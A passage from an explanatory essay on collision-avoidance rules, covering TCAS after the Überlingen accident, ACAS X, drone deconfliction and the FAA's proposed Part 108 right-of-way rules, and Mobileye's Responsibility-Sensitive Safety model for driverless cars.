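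The controller added that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, but it was at ten o'clock, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. Others in the cockpit had already seen the Boeing's lights and were following it on the TCAS display. Seeing it didn't help much because they couldn't judge its height or path by eye on a dark night. The aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, so the distance between them shrank by 2.5 nautical miles in the 12.5 seconds that the FAA allows for seeing and avoiding.

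In Zurich, the controller saw that the Tupolev had begun to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. He missed the Boeing crew's report because the Airbus crew called at the same time on the other frequency. His radar display updated every 12 seconds and didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before impact. As they descended, the two aircraft stayed within about 100 feet of each other in altitude.

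Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU concluded that the controller's late instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not told the Boeing to descend. The controller expected the Boeing to stay level, and the TCAS descent instruction depended on the Tupolev climbing.

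### Who has priority

Nobody had clearly told the Tupolev's crew whether to follow the controller or TCAS if their instructions conflicted. Their flight manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS order. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller took priority. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, left pilots to use their best judgement. A separate ICAO text warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order, but it was in a volume of mainly technical specifications.

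Training widened the difference between the crews. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS orders in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS, and Russia didn't require the system on domestic flights, so the Tupolev's crew had little experience with it. They were therefore not careless to follow the controller, who could apparently see both aircraft, spoke first and insisted.

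BFU argued that the only sensible procedure is for the crew to follow a TCAS order without delay and then report it. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 to require this even when a controller has said otherwise. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes that ICAO now agrees with what American pilots had already been taught. The FAA likewise tells pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre against TCAS.

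It makes sense to rank TCAS above the controller here because TCAS measures the distance every second and has already coordinated with the other aircraft which way each will go, while the controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. The controller also may not know that TCAS has issued an order, but a rule that binds the pilots works even then. Rules already barred controllers from contradicting an order that a pilot had reported, but in Zurich the report came 23 seconds after the order and went unheard. The FAA wrote that, as of 2011, most controllers could still learn of an order only from the pilot.

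This priority has exceptions. TCAS can't detect terrain, so warnings about the ground come first, and a pilot may refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft. FAA guidance also lets a crew disregard an order if it has definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear. After the collision over the Potomac, that last exception looks like the weakest part of the rule, because a pilot who mistakes another light for that aircraft can be just as sure.

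### When a crew goes the wrong way

Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7.0, which could in principle have prevented the collision by reversing its orders. If the Boeing's unit had ordered a climb while the Tupolev was still descending, the aircraft would have separated. But the designers had set strict conditions for reversals, since pilots would soon stop trusting orders that kept changing. One condition was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing never met it because they were descending at almost the same altitude.

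EUROCONTROL had developed a fix before the accident. When it simulated the collision with the fix in place, TCAS reversed its orders, and the aircraft passed safely as long as the Boeing's crew obeyed the new order. In 2008, U.S. and European bodies approved the standard for TCAS version 7.1, which recognises this kind of vertical chase. Version 7.1 is now compulsory in European airspace, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. A near collision over Japan in 2001, in which pilots also manoeuvred against TCAS, was another reason for the change.

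Version 7.1 also replaced the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. Monitoring in Europe had revealed many cases in which pilots did the opposite. The new order, "Level off, level off", sometimes requires a bigger change than necessary but is much harder to misunderstand.

TCAS assumes that a pilot will start to respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory examined recorded responses and found that only 13 per cent matched this assumption. Most of the other pilots went in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and some went the opposite way. Compliance was therefore much higher if slower and gentler responses count, but the computer's forecast of what its own pilot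 would do was usually too optimistic.

Pilots also follow some orders more often than others. The FAA reports that pilots did not follow most of the early orders that told a climbing aircraft to descend or a descending one to climb. The designers then had TCAS first tell such aircraft to limit their vertical speed, when there was still room, since the pilots probably meant to level off anyway. By 2011 the FAA considered wrong-way responses rare. It attributed most cases of no response to pilots who could see the other aircraft or were on parallel approaches in good weather.

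Even though pilots don't always follow its instructions, TCAS prevents far more near collisions than it causes. The FAA's safety studies estimated that the system would reduce near collisions by more than 90 percent. They also found that it would cause a few in encounters that would otherwise have been harmless.

### ACAS X

The engineers who wrote TCAS had to anticipate awkward encounters and add a special condition for each. Its successor, ACAS X, gets its decisions in a different way, which Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) set out in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making a series of choices when the results are partly down to chance. The model has four parts:

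- The states describe the situation, including the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are close horizontally and any order already in force.
- The actions are the possible orders, including none.
- The probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, allowing for pilots who respond late and intruders that change course.
- The costs are very high for a near collision and low for an alert, with extra charges for disruptive orders such as a reversal.

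A computer then finds the cheapest action for every state by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. There, the cost of each state is known, because the aircraft are either too close or they aren't. One second earlier, the cost of an action is its own charge plus the average cost of the states it may lead to. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, then

J(s) = the minimum over actions a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)],

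where C is the immediate charge, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum covers all the possible next states. The computer repeats this second by second until it has covered the whole encounter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If staying silent leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision, the expected penalty for silence is 10. An order to climb that cuts the chance to 1 in 100,000 has an expected penalty of 1.1, so the system gives the order. If silence leaves only a 1 in 20,000 chance, its expected penalty is 0.5, and the system stays silent. The chance of collision under silence already accounts for the option of giving an order later, so the system can wait when the expected penalty for waiting is low.

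All this happens before any flight, and the aircraft carries the results as a table of penalties. In the air, the sensors can't determine the state exactly, so the system weighs several likely states, looks up the penalty for each action in each state, and picks the action with the lowest average penalty.

The table is a fixed rule, much like a social law, but the system needs monitoring to determine which entry applies. It then only has to look up the answer, which avoids working out what to do in the short time available. TCAS already divided the work roughly like this, but in ACAS X, people choose the model and the penalties for undesirable outcomes, and a computer derives the rules from them.

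This makes the system easier to revise, since designers can change a cost in the model and solve it again instead of rewriting many special cases. But no engineer wrote the individual entries, and a bad assumption about pilots or traffic can affect many of them without being obvious in any one. The table exists before the flight, so people can check it. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) worked out mathematically when an order is safe, compared this with a development version of ACAS X, and found that some of that version's orders conflicted with their safety theorem.

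ACAS X also can't make a crew follow its advisories. It can allow for slow responses, but airliner pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so the rule settled after Überlingen, that advisories take priority over a controller's instructions, matters just as much.

The standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, came out in 2018, and the FAA has since set requirements for approving the equipment. ACAS Xa can coordinate with TCAS, which is necessary because both systems will be in use for years. In 2026 most airliners still carry TCAS II, the system on flight 5342.

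## Delivery drones, planned routes and the duty to give way

A delivery drone has no pilot on board to watch for other aircraft or obey a TCAS order. In the United States it normally flies below 400 feet (122 metres), well beneath cruising airliners but at heights that helicopters, crop-spraying planes and paragliders also use. Drone companies therefore try to prevent as many conflicts as they can before take-off by comparing their planned flights and changing those that would overlap in space and time, which engineers call strategic deconfliction.

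The practice took hold around Dallas, where several companies were flying or about to fly in the same area. The FAA asked operators to propose ways of keeping drones from hitting one another, according to CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations*, an article based on an interview with the head of drone traffic management at Wing, a sister company of Google. The system they built started with four service providers. By 2026 some 15 companies were using it for about 5,000 flights a day.

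### One delivery, layer by layer

The operator's software first turns the drone's route into a series of reservations. Each one covers a block of airspace with horizontal boundaries, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time. This is called a four-dimensional volume, with time as the fourth dimension. The block is larger than the drone, and the time slot is longer than the crossing should take, to allow for gusts and small delays.

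The operator then files these volumes with an automated traffic service. The services exchange plans under a common technical standard and compare each new volume with those already on file. Two volumes conflict only if they overlap on the map, in height and in time. If they do, the software changes the path or the departure time and checks again.

After take-off, the service checks that the drone stays inside its own volumes, which is called conformance monitoring. Other operators have planned around those volumes, so a drone that strays or runs late may enter one of theirs. NASA's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* classifies both this check and alerts about conflicts that develop in flight as tactical separation.

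The last layer is detect and avoid, the sensors and software that an uncrewed aircraft uses to find other aircraft in flight and steer clear of them. Picking up ADS-B broadcasts is easy, but it works only for aircraft that send them. To find "non-cooperative" aircraft, which broadcast nothing, the operator needs a sensor such as a camera or radar, on the drone or on the ground. The drone carries out the manoeuvre itself, so no pilot can disobey the order, as an airliner's pilot still can with ACAS X.

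### A late departure

As an invented example, suppose drone A is flying east and drone B north, and their routes cross in a block of air 200 metres wide. A has reserved the block from 12:03 to 12:04, and B has reserved it from 12:05 to 12:06. The reservations cover the same space but are a minute apart, so the service accepts both.

Now A's package is late, so the drone is running 90 seconds behind schedule. It needs the block from 12:04:30 to 12:05:30, which overlaps B's slot by 30 seconds. If A's operator files the new times before take-off, the service detects the overlap. It can then hold A on the ground for another 90 seconds, until B's slot has ended, or route A above B.

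A delay that builds up in the air is harder to handle. In still air, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 4 kilometres in 200 seconds. A headwind of 5 metres per second cuts its ground speed to 15 metres per second, and the same trip takes 267 seconds. The 67-second delay is longer than the one-minute gap between A and B. The drones may still miss each other, since each needs only about ten seconds to cross the block, but the plan no longer guarantees it. Conformance monitoring has to detect the delay, and one of the drones has to change what it is doing.

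Operators could reserve each block for longer. With three-minute slots, A's delay might do no harm, but the block could take at most 20 flights an hour instead of 60. Strict social laws involve the same trade-off between tolerating error and leaving room for traffic.

The best figures on how this works in practice come from Flytrex, a delivery company that shares airspace with Wing at two places near Dallas. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports that the two companies made about 8,000 flights in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and Flytrex counted no conflicts. At one site, a Wing base is only 1.36 miles from the center of Flytrex's delivery area. Competitors can evidently exchange plans automatically, at least on this scale. The figures are weaker evidence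 about collisions, because they show whether the software kept the plans apart, not how close the drones came to each other or to anything else.

### The crane in Tolleson

A traffic service can compare only the plans that operators file. A helicopter on its way to a road accident isn't in the system, and neither is a paraglider or a new obstacle on the ground.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, though the first drone's battery caught fire. The NTSB's factual reports, which the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, explain why the plan didn't include the crane. Amazon's ground crews scanned the surroundings from a rooftop each morning and again around midday. That day they first scanned at about 6:58 a.m. and saw nothing in the way. The crane was already at the building site, but its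 crew didn't raise it until between 7:30 and 8:00.

The drones' route ran about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's operator estimated the crane's height at 197 feet. The first drone left at 9:47 and hit the crane at 9:49. By then the crane had been up for almost two hours, and the next scan was a couple of hours away. The morning was calm and clear, with ten miles of visibility, so the weather doesn't explain the crash.

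The second collision is harder to excuse. The first drone's flight data ended at 9:49:03. NTSB Reports shows that the second drone left more than seven minutes later, at 9:56:25, and followed a similar route into the same crane. The crane's operator had stopped work and was still looking into the first impact. The morning scan could not have found a crane that wasn't up yet, but a rule that stops departures along a route when a drone on it goes missing would have kept the second drone on the ground. The NTSB's account doesn't cover what Amazon's staff knew during those seven minutes.

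It also doesn't give a probable cause or explain why the drones' own sensors didn't prevent the crash. According to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*, Amazon said it had found no fault in the drones and had added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona the day after the crash and planned to resume them the following day. More inspections shorten the time a plan can be out of date, but a crane can go up in half an hour and so could still appear between inspections.

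DroneXL (2025) reports that Pilot Institute, a flight training company, took the crash as evidence that regulators should require detect and avoid at all times, including for hazards on the ground. That is a step in the right direction, but Amazon was already using a detect-and-avoid system. A requirement to carry one would achieve little here unless it also specified what the system must be able to detect.

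### Who gives way under Part 108

The eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* currently requires small commercial drones to yield to all other aircraft. Most must also stay within their operator's sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. According to the technology company TTP, Part 108 would require strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring in controlled airspace and over more populated areas. Operators could buy these services from certified companies or provide their own if they met the same standards.

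The proposal would also reverse the usual order of priority. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for further comments, summarises the change. Drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to yield to an aircraft that

- broadcasts its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
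- is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports;
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- is over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated of five categories.

The proposal doesn't always pair the duty to yield with a requirement to be able to detect other aircraft. Drones would have to be able to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. The table combines the two requirements.

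| Crewed aircraft | Who gives way | Must the drone be able to detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position | Drone | Yes, from the broadcast |
| Not broadcasting, in Class B or C airspace | Drone | Yes |
| Not broadcasting, over a Category 5 area | Drone | Yes |
| Not broadcasting, taking off or landing elsewhere | Drone | No |
| Not broadcasting, anywhere else | Crewed aircraft | No |

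In the last row, the duty to avoid a collision shifts to the crewed aircraft. A farm pilot spraying a field in a plane with no transmitter, for example, would have to give way to any drone and could spot it only by eye, because the proposal forbids drones to transmit ADS-B Out. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that pilots' groups complained of a "one-way visibility gap", since a drone may detect some crewed aircraft whose pilots can't detect the drone electronically.

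Pilots struggle to spot even an airliner in time, and a drone is far smaller. In its comments on the proposal, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025), which represents 300,000 private pilots and aircraft owners, cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The estimated chance of seeing a small drone was far below 50 per cent in every case, and well under 10 per cent for the kind that hobbyists fly.

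So the farm pilot would have a duty that is very hard to carry out, and the drone wouldn't need any way to compensate for that difficulty. At sea, by contrast, even the stand-on vessel has to act if the other ship doesn't.

The problem in the fourth row is that a drone would have to yield to a plane landing at a small airstrip, but would not need any way to detect a plane that broadcasts nothing. According to General Aviation News (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), whose members fly light and home-built aircraft, pointed out that the legal definition of an airport is broad enough to include private airstrips. Operators could meet the duty to yield by planning routes that avoid every airstrip, but only if they know where all of them are.

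The proposal has some logic, because a drone with only a radio receiver can't yield to an aircraft it can't detect. The FAA would therefore make priority depend on being detectable, and a pilot who wants the right of way could buy a transmitter. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost and burden. The right-of-way rule would still put pressure on pilots to buy a transmitter.

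### What pilots and drone companies want

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received dealt with the right of way. AOPA's main objection is that priority in the air has long depended on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre. Many drones can stop and hover or change direction abruptly, so AOPA thinks they should nearly always yield, with narrow exceptions such as when hovering close to the ground to inspect something. It also wants drones to detect every crewed aircraft in all airspace, because transmitters fail and low-flying crews do much of their work far from busy airports.

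The FAA had written that crewed aircraft couldn't safely fly as close to structures as drones would. Vertical Aviation International (VAI), the helicopter industry's association, disputed this. Its *Part 108* explains that many VAI members do most of their flying at low altitude. Crews who work on power lines, for example, have to fly close to them.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) strongly opposed any rule that would shift responsibility for avoiding collisions from drone operators to pilots. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that ALPA was also wary of relying on more cockpit devices. Extra alerts could distract pilots, and pilots who trust them too much might look outside less. Balloonists and paraglider pilots objected that many of them can't practically carry a transmitter, and that they can't dodge a drone at short notice even if they know it is there.

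Cost is a large part of the dispute. The EAA argued that making private pilots buy equipment would mean asking them to subsidise commercial drone flights. AOPA also thinks the newcomers should pay, and notes that owners of crewed aircraft have for decades had to buy expensive equipment to use the airspace.

Drone companies disagree about whether drones should have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Wing opposes the requirement. In AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*, the company says that requirements for busy airspace and some densely populated areas "are not supported by evidence", and that the equipment would make small drones heavier, costlier and more complex. Amazon wants detect and avoid on every drone that flies under Part 108. It argues that transmitters will sometimes fail "even when properly installed", and that its own drones have detected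 crewed aircraft and steered around them. Amazon already has the technology, so a requirement would cost it less than its competitors, but its argument about failed transmitters is still sound.

The trade associations mostly want to rely more on crewed aircraft broadcasting their position. The Commercial Drone Alliance wants drones to keep yielding to aircraft that broadcast, but would require all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast. The Small UAV Coalition would let crewed aircraft keep priority below 500 feet only if they broadcast. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International favours several layers of protection, and wants the FAA to give credit for measures such as strategic deconfliction, restricted flight areas and pausing flights.

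Amazon's drone division left the Commercial Drone Alliance in March 2026 because the alliance opposed detect-and-avoid requirements. In a letter quoted in Gamereactor's *Amazon drone unit quits industry group over safety dispute*, the division called the alliance's position "incompatible" with its own safety standards. The division said it had tested its system on more than 70,000 flights.

Wing and AOPA want opposite things, but their arguments reveal the same flaw in the proposal. It would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position in Class B and C airspace, where most aircraft already have to broadcast and a drone would seldom meet one that doesn't, except after an equipment failure. It wouldn't require this in the countryside, where aircraft without transmitters are more common. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, criticises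 the use of population density for a similar reason. The number of people below a drone affects how much harm it would do if it fell, but is a poor guide to whether a crop sprayer is in the way. CSIS would require independent detection wherever drones have a real chance of meeting aircraft that don't broadcast, which seems a better test than either airspace class or population.

### Planning ahead or adjusting in flight

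Even if every aircraft broadcast its position, companies would still have to decide how much of each flight to plan before take-off. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported that Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter disagreed over strategic deconfliction, which plans flights to avoid conflicts before take-off, and dynamic deconfliction, which adjusts them along the way.

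Planning ahead suits package deliveries, because the operator knows the destination and can hold a drone on the ground for a minute or two with little disruption. It suits a rescue helicopter much less, because the crew may not know the route until they are in the air. Adjusting in flight can accommodate both and wastes less airspace on long reservations, but every aircraft needs up-to-date information about the others and enough time to act on it.

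The balance may also change with the amount of traffic. Commercial UAV News expects relatively few requests for changes in flight under the FAA's approach. But Skypuzzler says busier skies could need more of these changes than today's low-density operations do, according to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*. The company is developing what it calls a "digital air traffic controller" and hopes to sell it, so it has an interest in that forecast. Still, the more tightly operators pack their reservations, the more flights a single late drone can disrupt.

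Part 108 wasn't final as of 3 December 2026. The White House office that reviews federal regulations had been examining it since 10 July, and the FAA's legal deadline to issue it was 7 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). In January the FAA had reopened comments for two weeks on the right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other. Ambrose expected the final rule to restore crewed aircraft's right of way, at least at low altitudes where they share the air with drones.

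## A formal safety rule for driverless cars

The dispute over Part 108 is about who must give way when one party may not be able to detect the other. Driverless cars have to settle who gives way many times on every trip, often within a second or two and among human drivers who break the rules. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a mathematical answer called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built it from five rules that most drivers would accept:

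1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The Mobileye researchers wanted a formal model because test driving alone can't show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers assumed that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Any change to the planning software would require repeating the test.

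A car that follows RSS is supposed never to cause an accident, but it can still be in one. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. It could rule this out only by staying in the parking lot, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put it. They therefore borrowed the legal idea of a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver can prepare only for what others might reasonably do. RSS defines "reasonably" with numbers, and whoever breaks the resulting rules is responsible for the crash.

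### The following distance

Under the first rule, a car must stay far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. The calculation uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the braking that the rear car will at least apply once it responds.
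- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating when the front car brakes. During the response time it covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the rear car needs a further (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min). The front car also travels some distance before it stops, v_f²/(2·b_max), and the rear car can use that room. The minimum gap is the difference:

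d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative.

Comparing where the cars stop is enough because b_max is larger than b_min. If the two cars are ever at the same speed, the front car slows faster from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives the example values a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car covers 12.75 metres before it brakes and 84.5 metres while braking. The front car covers 39 metres, so the gap must be at least 58 metres. A response time of 1.5 seconds raises this to 99 metres. The extra second adds 41 metres, rather than the 25 metres a car covers in a second at constant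 speed, because the rear car may also accelerate during that time and then need more distance to stop.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions, with both cars at 25 metres per second | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Example values, response time 0.5 seconds | 58 m |
| Response time 1.5 seconds | 99 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 30 m |
| Rear car manages only 3, for example on a wet road | 86 m |
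| Front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 | 66 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 97 m |

### A fixed rule that needs constant measurement

Engineers or regulators can set the formula and the limits on braking and acceleration before a car leaves the factory. The gap and the two speeds change constantly, so the car has to keep measuring them. Hasuo stresses that the condition depends only on present values. The car can check it at any moment without predicting what the other driver will do, because the formula already accounts for the worst case.

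Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways. Cars driving side by side in separate lanes are too close along the road, but they are safe if the sideways gap between them is large enough. That gap must leave them a small distance apart even if both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct.

The reaction that RSS requires, called the proper response, depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If a car closes in on the one ahead in its lane, it must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is up, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. If a car moves across from the next lane, it must stop moving sideways.

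The check can also run as a separate monitor on a car's main driving software, which engineers call a simplex architecture. In Hasuo's description, the main software, which may include neural networks too complex to verify, normally drives the car. A small module monitors the RSS distances and, when one is about to become unsafe, hands control to a much simpler program that carries out the proper response. The main software takes over again once the distance is safe. Engineers then need to prove only that the module and the simple program work. But someone has to write and prove a rule for each kind of traffic situation, and the main software drives without this check in any situation that has no rule.

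### Right of way is given, not taken

Signs and traffic lights determine who has priority, but under RSS a green light doesn't entitle a car to drive into another one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. An approaching car with a green light must brake if it has room to. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a driver who runs a red light. A collision would be that driver's fault, but the car with priority could avoid it and should yield.

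The duty has a limit. A car must stop for a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against the lights while the car is still a safe distance away. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is closer than that and can't avoid a collision, the car isn't responsible.

Under the fifth rule, when another driver fails to respond properly, the car works out what would happen if that driver carried on. If it can avoid a collision by braking or steering, without breaking its duties to other road users, it must do so. This resembles the stand-on vessel's duty under Rule 17 at sea, but RSS gives a definite test for when the other party has failed to act. A driver who should be braking has failed if the response time has passed and their car isn't slowing by at least b_min.

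### Why nobody crashes if everybody complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to prove that the rules work. They show that each safe moment leads to another with no collision in between. The simplest case is a single lane where no car reverses.

The rear car starts from a standstill and may set off only when the gap ahead is safe. If the gap stays safe for the whole trip, the cars can't collide, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it could close. Otherwise, the gap at some point shrinks to the minimum distance. The rear car then has just enough room to avoid a collision even in the worst case, so if it responds properly, it will either restore a safe gap or stop before it reaches the front car. If it stops, it must wait until the gap is safe before driving on. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies the next time it gets too short.

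The argument extends to heavy traffic because a car can check each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit. With 20 cars nearby, it makes 20 comparisons instead of considering every combination of what the 20 drivers might do. This works only if the limits never contradict each other, so RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle closing in from behind, because the car might have to brake for one ahead at the same time.

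Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to lane changes, junctions and hidden traffic, and conclude that there would be no collisions if all road users complied, which they call "utopia". A single RSS car among human drivers gets a weaker guarantee. It won't hit the car in front as long as it measures the gap and speeds correctly, its brakes perform as expected and the other driver brakes no harder than b_max.

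### When the car sees wrongly

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) objects to RSS on the grounds that a car can't keep its distance from a vehicle ahead that its sensors have missed, so nothing guarantees that it will obey even the first rule.

Weast, who worked at Intel, argues that some missed objects don't matter, such as one 50 metres off the road, because the car would have done nothing differently if it had detected them. Weast worries less about the opposite error, braking for an object that isn't there, because it won't cause a crash if the driver behind has kept a safe distance. But Weast notes that human drivers often follow too closely to stop in time, so a car that brakes hard for nothing may well be hit from behind.

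Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three independent sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each has a probability p of a serious error in an hour, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most 6·c·p². The factor c accounts for errors that coincide, and equals 1 if errors coincide only by chance. If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1, the vote fails less than once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

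The vote's failure rate depends heavily on c. If two systems fail together a thousand times as often as chance would predict, the vote could fail about once in 1.7 million hours, which is not much rarer than fatal accidents among human drivers. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the two to make different mistakes, with the camera missing real objects and the lidar reporting false ones. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often the errors coincide.

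### When the front car brakes harder than expected

The rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake. Suppose the rear car keeps the 58 metres from the example, and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. The front car stops almost 8 metres sooner. If the rear car was accelerating and then brakes at only 4, it hits the front car at about 28 km/h. The fifth rule requires the rear car to brake harder if it can, but the proof no longer guarantees this will be enough.

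A higher b_max would cover more cases, but Weast points out that a car required to be safe behind any vehicle would always have to follow as if behind a race car. In the extreme case, it would treat every moving car as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, because they determine how much risk everyone on the road has to accept. They also suggest different values for wet or icy roads, so the car would have to monitor road conditions too.

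### What the car can't see

A car joining a main road beside a tall building may not see traffic until the last moment. If it had to allow for a hidden car coming at any speed, it could never join. RSS lets it assume a reasonable maximum speed for hidden cars and edge out slowly enough to be safe from any car within that limit.

A stationary car hidden by moving traffic is harder to deal with. A car may be following another at a safe distance when the one ahead suddenly swerves around a broken-down vehicle. At 25 metres per second, the rear car in the example may need 97 metres to stop, but the broken-down vehicle could be little more than 58 metres away. RSS doesn't require the larger gap because it lets the rear car assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it.

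The rear car may then hit the obstacle even though it followed the rules. The car that swerved broke them but wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident may have no clearly responsible party. They consider the longer gap impractical on a motorway, and they are probably right, but without it the passengers in the rear car could be hurt even if their car follows the rules.

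### Too much caution, and the wrong kind

The gap of 58 metres puts the rear car 2.3 seconds behind the front one. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, motorway drivers commonly leave much less than 1.5 seconds. Other drivers would probably move into a gap that large, and the RSS car would have to drop back each time. If the car can count on braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs only 30 metres, but its passengers would feel the harder braking. Hasuo cites other work that also shortens the distance by letting the car swerve as well as brake.

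The RSS distances are also too cautious for finding weak points in driving software. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenarios, looks for situations that a car could physically survive but the software under test fails to handle. The normal distances would rule out too many of these, so ScenePilot replaces them with a version based on physical limits.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, looked for unwanted consequences by translating some of the rules into a formal logic of obligations. They found that a ban on taking the right of way isn't enough, because everybody can obey it by waiting, so they added a duty on the group to let somebody go. Under one version of the rule, a car that skidded into a junction and couldn't stop would have had a duty to make everybody else give way, even though it had no means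 of doing so.

They also object that an RSS car considers only collisions that involve itself. A driver who keeps braking for no good reason may cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car to run into that one. Under RSS, the first driver wouldn't be responsible. The objection doesn't affect the proof, because the third car could stop in time if all the drivers kept their RSS distances. But it matters in ordinary traffic, where many drivers follow too closely and a considerate driver would allow for that.

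### A protocol that also guarantees progress

RSS has a proof of safety but not of liveness. Its rules let cars move fairly assertively, but they don't guarantee that every car will eventually arrive. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh et al., 2020) presents a protocol that guarantees both safety and liveness if every car follows it. The protocol is a social law for traffic that includes some negotiation.

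The protocol divides the road into squares and time into steps. Every car has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. At each step, the cars choose their moves in turn, starting with those in front. A car may make its chosen move only if the move causes no collision and leaves every car, itself included, with a backup plan that still works. If all the backup plans work at the start, they still work after every step, and no collision can happen.

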